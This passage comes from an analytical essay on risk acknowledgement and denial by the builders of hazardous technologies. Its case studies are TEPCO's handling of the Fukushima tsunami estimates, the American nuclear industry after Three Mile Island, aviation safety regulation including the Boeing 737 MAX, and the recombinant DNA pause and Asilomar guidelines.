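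Tohoku Electric also had a much easier test than TEPCO, because it never faced a calculation that put its plant under water. Its 2002 tsunami estimate of 13.6 metres was 1.2 metres below the plant's ground level, so accepting it did not require extra protection.

### The 15.7-metre wave

In 2002 a Japanese government research body published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Pacific coast. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 that causes a large tsunami could occur anywhere in a zone that included the sea off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. It estimated the chance of one occurring somewhere in the zone within 30 years at about 20%.

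TEPCO began to deal seriously with the assessment when it had to recheck its plants against new earthquake guidelines. The Tokyo High Court reconstructed what happened in a June 2025 judgment. For a meeting of the company's top executives in February 2008, staff prepared a slide warning that the expected wave would rise to at least 7.7 metres. The minutes record no discussion of it. In June, engineers spent more than an hour and a half briefing Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. They had moved a model of the 1896 earthquake south to the sea off Fukushima and obtained a wave of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. The water there would be 5.7 metres deep and would flood the buildings of Units 1 to 4.

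The number startled everyone at the briefing. Keeping out such a wave would take a wall about 10 metres high on ground 10 metres above sea level, or a wall about 3 metres high with an offshore breakwater. One engineer told Muto that the government's assessment gave no clear grounds for expecting such an earthquake off Fukushima. But he said that nobody could rule it out scientifically and that the regulator's experts would expect TEPCO to allow for it.

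Muto asked for more details and told the engineers to find out what permits a breakwater would need. In July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question first. Greens Japan's *【論説】東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a political party's protest against the court's ruling, stresses that management took no protective measures in the meantime. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

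Muto had real reasons to doubt the assessment. Disaster-prevention officials in the Cabinet Office had objected to it before it came out, and the body that wrote it later rated its estimates of where and how often such earthquakes would occur C on a scale from A to D. In a 2004 survey, seismologists on average gave 60% weight to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere in the zone and 40% to the view that none would happen off Fukushima. Tohoku Electric was sceptical too, and in 2008 it was planning to consult experts on its view that it did not have to design for the assessment, although two other nuclear operators were preparing as if the assessment were right.

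The decision depended heavily on which probability TEPCO used. A 2004 analysis for the company put the chance of a 10-metre wave at Unit 4 slightly below 1 in 100,000 a year. A court later put the cost of the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. With those two figures, the expected loss would be about 130 million yen a year, too little to justify a large sea wall. The government's earthquake estimate of 20% in 30 years works out at about 0.7% a year for the whole zone. If, for illustration, one in ten of those earthquakes flooded the plant, the expected loss would be about 10 billion yen a year.

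TEPCO could reasonably have called the danger uncertain, but by leaving the plant unchanged while the experts deliberated, it acted as if the lower figure were right. It could instead have installed watertight doors and put spare power supplies on high ground, which would have cost far less than a giant wall.

### When a safeguard looks like an admission

For decades, Japan's government and power companies had assured people living near nuclear plants that a serious accident would not happen. Japanese critics call this belief *anzen shinwa*, the safety myth. It gave TEPCO a reason other than cost to avoid safeguards.

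A reform task force inside TEPCO (2012) reported that staff had worried that new measures against severe accidents would make local residents think the existing plants were unsafe and give momentum to the anti-nuclear movement. They also feared that admitting the need for such measures would expose the company to lawsuits and might force it to shut its plants until the measures were in place. They thought that disclosing studies of tsunami risk could lead to an immediate shutdown. The company had completed a set of precautions against severe accidents in 2002 and added none afterwards.

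When TEPCO wrote this, it stood to gain from showing contrition because it needed public trust to restart its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. But the papers for Muto's briefing in June 2008 support what it wrote. They describe a "risk" in showing the current results to outside experts. They also state that TEPCO could not finish building protection before its report to the regulator was due in 2009, so it would have to decide how to present its findings.

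Neighbours cannot inspect a reactor, so they judge it partly by what its owner does. Suppose they think a plant has a 5% chance of being dangerous (the numbers here are invented). They expect the owner to build a sea wall 80% of the time if the plant is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. If the owner builds one, they should raise their estimate from 5% to about 46%. If they expected owners of safe plants to build sea walls half the time, they should raise it only to about 8%.

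A company that promises absolute safety has told its neighbours that no new safeguards are needed, so they will take any it builds as a sign of danger. The stronger the promise, the more alarming each new safeguard becomes. Even managers who privately come to doubt the promise will then find it hard to act on their doubts, so denial can block safeguards after the people in charge have stopped believing it.

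The problem is much smaller before a plant exists. In 1968 Tohoku Electric could choose high ground without suggesting that anything it had already built was unsafe, whereas building a seawall at Fukushima Daiichi in 2008 would have raised doubts about the plant's safety over nearly forty years of operation. The problem is also smaller when a rule applies to every plant, because it implies little about the safety of any one of them. TEPCO still feared such rules because they might require expensive changes to its older reactors.

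Some of TEPCO's staff were sincerely confident. The task force found that the employee who assessed tsunamis thought 5.7 metres was cautious because it was nearly double the highest wave on record, 3.1 metres in 1960. Like the Shuttle managers' safety factor of three, this measured a margin from the wrong starting point. The records went back only a few centuries. Other departments accepted the figure without checking it, and TEPCO's risk committee discussed tsunamis only as a threat to the company's licence. It was not generally recognised that water rising above ground level could disable every safeguard at once.

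Obonai and Watanabe, by contrast, recommend calculating the probabilities of accidents at Onagawa, partly because doing so forces a company to accept that an accident can happen. However, they were writing after Fukushima, when it had become much easier to say so.

### A regulator that shared the belief

A strict regulator could have solved TEPCO's problem by ordering the safeguards. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed a commission to find out why this did not happen, and in 2012 the commission published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission held 900 hours of hearings and described TEPCO's relationship with its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), as "regulatory capture". This means that a regulator comes to serve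 the industry it is supposed to control.

The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to beSpacific's *Report*. It attributed the accident mainly to organisations and rules that supported faulty reasoning, and less to individual incompetence. In one of its examples, a government safety commission told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

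*Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four investigations into the disaster, warns that each body that set up an inquiry expected the others to be biased. But TEPCO had little reason to exaggerate its own reluctance, and its account fits the parliamentary commission's. The regulator also depended on the promise of absolute safety, because if it had ordered a major safeguard, people would have asked why it had allowed the plant to run without one.

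Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator in September 2012, but the temptation to hide bad news remains. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) reported that two leaders of a Japanese nuclear company had resigned after a scandal over tampering with earthquake data.

### What the courts decided

Courts have mostly ruled for TEPCO's executives and the state in cases over whether the executives committed a crime, whether they owed the company damages, and whether the state should compensate evacuees.

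In the criminal case, lawyers acting as prosecutors charged the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, with negligence. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* attributes 44 deaths to the accident, mainly among sick and elderly people who had to evacuate. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdicts in 2023, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*. Katsumata died in October 2024. In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the last appeals, which made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. According to Newsday, the court reasoned that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable.

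A group of TEPCO's shareholders brought the second case. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen. It found that a fifth executive had also neglected his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident. On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award. It held that directors had a legal duty to act only if such a tsunami was foreseeable enough, and that this one was not. According to Greens Japan, the judges added that the former executives should bear a heavy "social responsibility".

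Evacuees also sued the state for failing to regulate TEPCO. The Supreme Court of Japan rejected their claims in *損害賠償請求事件* (2022). JAIF, an industry association, reported that the vote was three to one. The majority thought that measures based on the 2002 assessment would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came. Lower courts have followed this ruling. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group actions, leaving in place rulings that TEPCO must pay and the state need not. 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, describes the same result that September at the Osaka District Court, which awarded some of the 221 plaintiffs about 90 million yen in all. These payments do not show that TEPCO was negligent, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accidents whether or not it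 was at fault.

The acquittals are a serious objection to calling TEPCO's conduct risk denial, but not a decisive one. A court decides whether the evidence was strong enough to make inaction unlawful. Builders can stay within the law and still treat a danger as negligible without the evidence to justify doing so.

Jiji Press' *国の賠償責任認めず 原発避難訴訟、一審判決を変更* (2024) reports that the Osaka High Court, ruling on the state's liability, thought a wave of about 15.7 metres was predictable. But the court concluded that a lot of seawater would probably still have entered the site even if the state had ordered suitable precautions and TEPCO had taken them. If that is right, acknowledging the danger might not have prevented the disaster.

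The argument is strongest for a sea wall, because engineers would have based its height and position on the predicted wave. It is weaker for measures that assume the wall might fail. The Tokyo District Court thought in 2022 that making buildings and equipment rooms watertight would very probably have prevented the accident, and a watertight door did protect vital pumps at Onagawa. TEPCO's own task force concluded that the company could have acted on the earlier tsunami estimates by adding layers of protection. It seems likely that TEPCO would have reduced the damage if it had taken the 2008 calculation seriously, but it is less certain that it would have saved all three reactors.

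### The American industry after Three Mile Island

An accident had similarly forced American nuclear companies to confront their technology's risks in 1979. On 28 March, a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the reactor's core melted, but little radiation escaped.

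President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported that October that because plants had operated for years without any known injury to the public, the belief that they were safe enough had become a conviction. It said this helped explain why nobody had taken steps that could have prevented the accident, and it urged the industry to assume instead that "nuclear power is by its very nature potentially dangerous".

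The commission had good evidence of missed warnings. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it had still not done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island more than a year later.

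In December 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Like the shared safety bodies of commercial aviation, it lets competitors learn from each other's mistakes. About every two years, its inspectors and engineers from other companies spend roughly two weeks at each plant and then grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so they know whose plants scored lowest.

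These peer reviews largely avoid TEPCO's problem. Every plant has them and reviewers nearly always find something to improve, so making a repair does not amount to admitting that the plant was unsafe. Keeping the reviews secret helps staff speak openly, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from learning its grade.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that INPO's member companies cooperated because they feared that another serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. American law also required every reactor owner to contribute to compensation after a large accident. The companies' executives had strong reasons to want nuclear power to succeed, which gave them an interest in their rivals' safety.

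According to INPO, the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and none by the late 1990s. Reactors also produced about 90% of their maximum possible output by the early 2000s, up from less than 60% in 1980. These figures are reassuring, but they measure safety only indirectly, because a plant can run smoothly while a rare danger grows. At the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only its thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had caught the problem in time.

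No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but that is only weak evidence that reactors became safer. The country had accumulated about 400 reactor-years before the accident and has added more than 4,000 since. Even if the risk of a meltdown had always been 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, there would have been roughly a 10% chance of at least one in the first 400 reactor-years and a 37% chance of none in the next 4,000. The sharp fall in shutdowns is better evidence of improvement.

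It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from changed attitudes, because much else changed too. After 1979 the NRC required better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and stationed inspectors at the plants. In 1980 the companies set up a mutual insurer that required INPO membership and later based its premiums partly on INPO's grades. From the late 1990s, many plants sold electricity in competitive markets, where every unplanned shutdown cost their owners money.

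The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania gives some idea of how these pressures worked together. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC shut it after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing report on its top management, and this peer pressure helped to remove the chief executive and president within months.

A change of attitude probably mattered most at the start, because no law required the companies to found INPO. Regulators and insurers gave them reasons to keep following its advice after the shock faded. Japan's power companies set up an institute partly modelled on INPO in 2005, but it had much less power over its members. In 2008, TEPCO put aside its calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami.

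## Commercial aviation: an industry that asked to be regulated

TEPCO's staff worried that new safeguards would make people think their plants were dangerous. American aircraft makers and airlines in the 1920s had less reason to worry about this, because most people already thought flying was dangerous. Safety rules were more likely to reassure the public than alarm it, and the industry asked the government for them. This makes aviation the strongest historical example of builders who admitted a danger because they wanted their technology to succeed.

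### Selling flight to people who feared it

After the First World War, the American government sold thousands of military aircraft cheaply, and pilots toured the country performing stunts and selling rides. They needed no licence, and nobody inspected their planes. Flying for the government was hardly safer. The National Archives' *The New Frontier of Aviation* (2021) reports that the Air Mail Service had one death for every 273,000 miles flown in 1921. At that rate, about one in every hundred trips between New York and San Francisco would have been fatal.

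In 1921 more than fifty airline executives, manufacturers and pilots petitioned the president for federal leadership. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, said aviation was the only industry that wanted government regulation. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, finds this not quite accurate and describes an aviation lobby that was often too divided to act together. But many of its members had a commercial reason to want rules. Manufacturers hoped that official certificates would drive out unsafe designs and persuade people to trust the rest.

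Airlines had motives besides public fear for seeking regulation. They wanted to avoid a different set of laws in every state. They also wanted the government to pay for beacons and emergency landing fields, and an industry accepts regulation more easily when it expects subsidies to come with it. Airlines had no liability insurance, and once Congress opened airmail routes to private companies in 1925, large investors had money at stake as well.

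President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's history *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, the act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and run aids to navigation. It also required him to foster air commerce, so one department had to both promote and regulate flying. By the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's count, American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. The rules probably helped, but so did mail contracts, better aircraft and excitement over Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris in 1927.

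Manufacturers did not want strict rules for every kind of flying. In 1945 their Personal Aircraft Council asked for rules for private planes to be more like those for cars and praised what the car industry had achieved without government interference, according to the American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945). An airline has to win the trust of strangers, but someone who buys a plane to fly himself has to trust only his own skill.

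### The fight over crash reports

The 1926 act required the Department of Commerce to publish the causes of accidents. As Johnson (2000) recounts in *The "Rock"*, the department's new Aeronautics Branch did so at first, but pilots, manufacturers and operators protested so strongly that it switched to half-yearly statistics. In January 1930 an airliner crashed and burned near Fairfax Airport, and the airline's employees destroyed the wreckage as soon as they had moved the bodies. The federal inspector who had allowed this explained that "we are trying to sell aviation to the public" and that wreckage made a bad impression.

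Because the industry wanted to win passengers, it therefore both asked for safety rules and hid its crashes. Its choice depended on whether the public would see a given disclosure as part of a solution.

Officials' better argument for secrecy was that witnesses would speak freely only in confidence. Senator Hiram Bingham described a fatal crash that inspectors could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot confided that the two had been drinking. But the department was giving some findings to airlines while withholding them from the victims' families, which was much harder to defend.

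The policy collapsed after 31 March 1931, when Knute Rockne, the country's most famous football coach, died in an airliner crash in Kansas. Public interest was so great that within days the branch blamed a broken propeller. It then found the propeller buried under the engine and blamed ice instead. In 1934 Congress passed a compromise that let investigators publish their findings and compel witnesses to testify, but barred the use of their reports in lawsuits.

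The investigators still worked for the department that regulated flying, so a thorough investigation might embarrass their own employer. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and made it fully independent of the regulators in 1975. The board can recommend safeguards but cannot order them, and its conclusions about the cause of an accident are still inadmissible in court.

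### A ridge in Virginia

Investigations begin only after a crash, so the industry also needed to hear about mistakes that nearly caused one. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood how low they could safely fly and narrowly missed a ridge. They reported the mistake through United's confidential scheme, and United warned its pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

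The FAA clarified its instructions for such approaches and in 1975 set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in April 1976 NASA took over the scheme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, unless the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

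Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in about two million reports. These are useful for discovering hazards but can't show how common each one is, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are choosing to report.

Better instructions did not solve the general problem of crews flying sound aircraft into ground they could not see. In the mid-1970s the FAA also required airliners to carry an alarm that measured the distance to the ground directly below. The alarm gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet strayed off course near Cali, Colombia, and hit a mountain about 12 seconds after the alarm sounded, killing 159 people. Engineers were already developing a system that compared an aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and could warn the crew much earlier.

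In 1997 a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA and the industry responded by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brought together airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials. The team studied past accidents, estimated how many each proposed safeguard would have prevented, and chose the safeguards expected to prevent the most accidents for the effort. The terrain map was first on its list. Some airlines installed it voluntarily, and in 2000 the FAA ordered the rest to do so by 2005. American airlines have not lost a passenger jet in this way since Cali.

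Thirty years passed between the United crew's report and the installation of a map in every airliner. Many operators installed this last safeguard only when a regulator gave them a deadline, even though the industry openly discussed the danger.

### How much safer flying became

Arnold Barnett of MIT measures the risk of flying as deaths per passenger boarding. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his worldwide figures.

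| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 in about half a century, roughly halving every ten years. These figures include deaths from deliberate attacks but not from Covid-19 caught on planes.

The joint safety team claims that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work, so the fall is only limited evidence that the team was effective. Airliners now crash so rarely in the United States that one large accident can substantially change a decade's figures, and a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period ended.

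IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight of them killed 394 people on board, up from seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths in 2024. Two crashes caused over 77% of the 2025 deaths, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. IATA's five-year average is six fatal accidents a year, and at that rate chance alone would produce eight or more about one year in four. Fatal accidents have still become rarer over the longer term, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

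Much of this progress would have happened in an industry with worse attitudes. Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced. Radio beacons and radar helped crews find their position, and later devices alerted them to other aircraft. Regulators required better training, and airlines faced enormous claims after a crash. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of agencies such as the FAA and the NTSB.

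Better machines can't explain everything, though, because airlines everywhere can buy them. Barnett sorted countries into three groups by their safety records, and in 2018–22 passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. How countries train crews, maintain aircraft and supervise airlines must account for much of that gap. Openness about mistakes may be part of it, but richer countries also have newer aircraft and better airports. By IATA's figures, airlines that had passed its safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 and the others had 2.55, but careful airlines may be more willing to undergo the audit.

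The history of the reporting system is better evidence that attitudes matter, because pilots distrusted the FAA's version but used NASA's. Investigators could learn about many errors only if the people who made them were willing to report them.

### What Boeing left out of the manual

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

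In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two of the relevant sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise this as a familiar emergency and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

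Investigators for the US House transportation committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more work on certification and training. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX.

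In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. Later that year he discovered that the software now worked at low speeds and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the agency. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. Boeing had admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

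On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The evening before, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. They reported only some of what had happened, and the airline's engineers cleared the aircraft to fly.

Boeing then told pilots about MCAS. In November an American captain complained to the confidential reporting system that the MAX's manual was "almost criminally insufficient". In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two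 crashes to 346.

By then, everyone responsible for safety had received some kind of warning. The agency had even calculated the risk, but it judged that reminding pilots of the emergency procedure would make the aircraft safe enough until the new software was ready.

### What the investigators found

Indonesian investigators listed nine factors behind the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, its reliance on one sensor and information missing from the manual, but also a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the airline's poor maintenance records. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS for the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The NTSB agreed that the software had played a central part, but objected that the investigators had written too little about the crew's performance.

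Better pilots might have saved either aircraft, as another crew did the night before the Lion Air crash. That doesn't excuse Boeing, because the safety of its design depended on how ordinary pilots would react to a failure, and it had decided not to tell them about the system that might fail. The House committee's final report, in September 2020, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing and grossly inadequate oversight by the FAA.

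Boeing's conduct included both kinds of risk denial. Its engineers seem to have sincerely believed that pilots would cope, although the 2012 simulator test should have made them doubt it. Concealing MCAS's capabilities to avoid extra training was strategic, even if the people responsible did not expect the concealment to cause a crash.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for about 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, limited it to a single push each time the nose rose too high, and accepted simulator training after all. Its direct losses passed $20 billion. Even paying Southwest's discount on all of the roughly 5,000 aircraft then on order would have cost only about $5 billion. Admitting the risk would have been the better commercial decision, but it would have meant accepting a certain, immediate cost to avoid crashes that were only a possibility.

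Barnett's rates imply roughly 1,000 passenger deaths worldwide in 2018–22. The two MAX crashes, out of hundreds of thousands of flights, accounted for about a third of them. Both airlines belonged to countries in his worst group, so the crashes did not affect the safety record of the United States, where Boeing had designed the aircraft and the FAA had approved it.

### After the grounding

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the case after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. In January 2024, two days before that period ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to make a repair and refitted it without the four bolts that held it in place, and that nobody had recorded the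 work.

The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department reached a new deal with Boeing that required no guilty plea and committed the company to $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the charge that November, although he doubted that dismissal served the public interest.

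### How acknowledgement can decay

Boeing had some direct evidence of a problem with its safety culture while it was developing the MAX. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and in a 2016 survey 39% of the Boeing employees with this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under a law passed after the MAX crashes reported that many Boeing employees did not understand the company's reporting systems or trust them to protect people who spoke up. A popular explanation for Boeing's decline is that its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas put accountants in charge of engineers, but this is hard to test.

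Success may have weakened the industry's commercial reason to admit risk. In 1926 frightened passengers could take the train, so airlines had to show that they were dealing with the danger. By 2016 few passengers knew which model they would be flying on, let alone what software it used, and their fear returned only after people had died. Boeing's immediate customers were airlines, which wanted a plane that needed little new training.

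Regulators can also lose the habit of acting on warnings. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter hit an American Eagle jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people, 64 of them on the jet. No crash of an American airliner had killed more than one passenger since 2009. The NTSB found that in just over three years helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times, and had passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times. The FAA had these records before the collision but kept the helicopter route open, much as NASA had kept flying the Shuttle despite damage to its O-rings.

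## Recombinant DNA: scientists who raised the alarm about their own work

The biologists who first spliced genes from different species asked their colleagues to stop some experiments before the work was known to have hurt anyone, whereas airlines asked for regulation after years of fatal crashes. The biologists were enthusiastic about the technique. One later won a Nobel Prize for this work, and another founded a company based on it.

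### From a phone call to a pause

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. Researchers usually insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main chromosome. They put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. The usual host, *Escherichia coli*, was the main worry because strains of it live in the human gut and swap genes with bacteria that cause disease.

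In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plans at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a biologist there, phoned Berg to object. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was indignant but dropped his plan to put the virus into *E. coli*. Pollack had reason to worry about accidents. Fredrickson recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that molecular biologists handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, and that many had only rudimentary training in handling germs.

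In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique simple enough for almost any laboratory to use. Scientists began phoning Berg to ask for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they hadn't thought about the risks at all.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. Nobody could enforce the request, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,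 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed it.

The signatories did not want to abandon the technology. Cohen and Boyer signed, and that November Stanford applied for a patent on their method. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, also signed. He later told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, that "we wanted to seem like good guys".

The pause was also fairly easy to join. It covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Rivals stopped together, so nobody lost a discovery to a competitor who kept working.

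### Stronger barriers for riskier experiments

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the research. They disagreed for days. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which by Berg's account "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers wrote their proposals overnight, and nearly everyone accepted them the next morning. The result was therefore due in some part to fear of lawsuits, and of government rules if scientists made none of their own.

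The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with physical and biological barriers. Physical barriers keep microbes inside the laboratory, and biological barriers are weakened microbes that would die if they got out.

| Estimated risk | Example | Physical barriers | Biological barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
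| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking | None required |
| Low | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Safest microbes available |
| Moderate | Putting monkey DNA into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure low enough that air flows inwards | Microbes that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
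| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Tested microbes that can grow only in the laboratory |

Monkey DNA ranked as riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The statement said nobody should yet do experiments that were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous germs or the genes for toxins.

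Combining the barriers helps because they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of letting a microbe escape and that an escaped microbe has a 1 in a million chance of establishing itself. If those chances are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100 million.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that followed this pattern in June 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the stricter levels, scientists altered K-12 so that sunlight and bile acids harmed it and it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature.

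The guidelines applied only to researchers with federal funding, but most American researchers in the field needed that funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission. The NIH penalised his existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones for three years.

### The danger turns out smaller

The Asilomar statement had allowed that many of the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears. They put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into plasmids in K-12, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected.

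In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, never published, in which he wrote that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. That record could not rule out a small risk. If each study had carried a 1 in 100 chance of visible harm, there would still have been about an 8% chance of seeing none in 250 studies. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been 78%. Researchers had also done much of this work behind the barriers, so it provided little evidence of what would happen without them.

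Better evidence came from relaxing the rules. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the NIH lowered most containment levels in December 1978, lowered them again twice in 1980, and in July 1981 exempted experiments in K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

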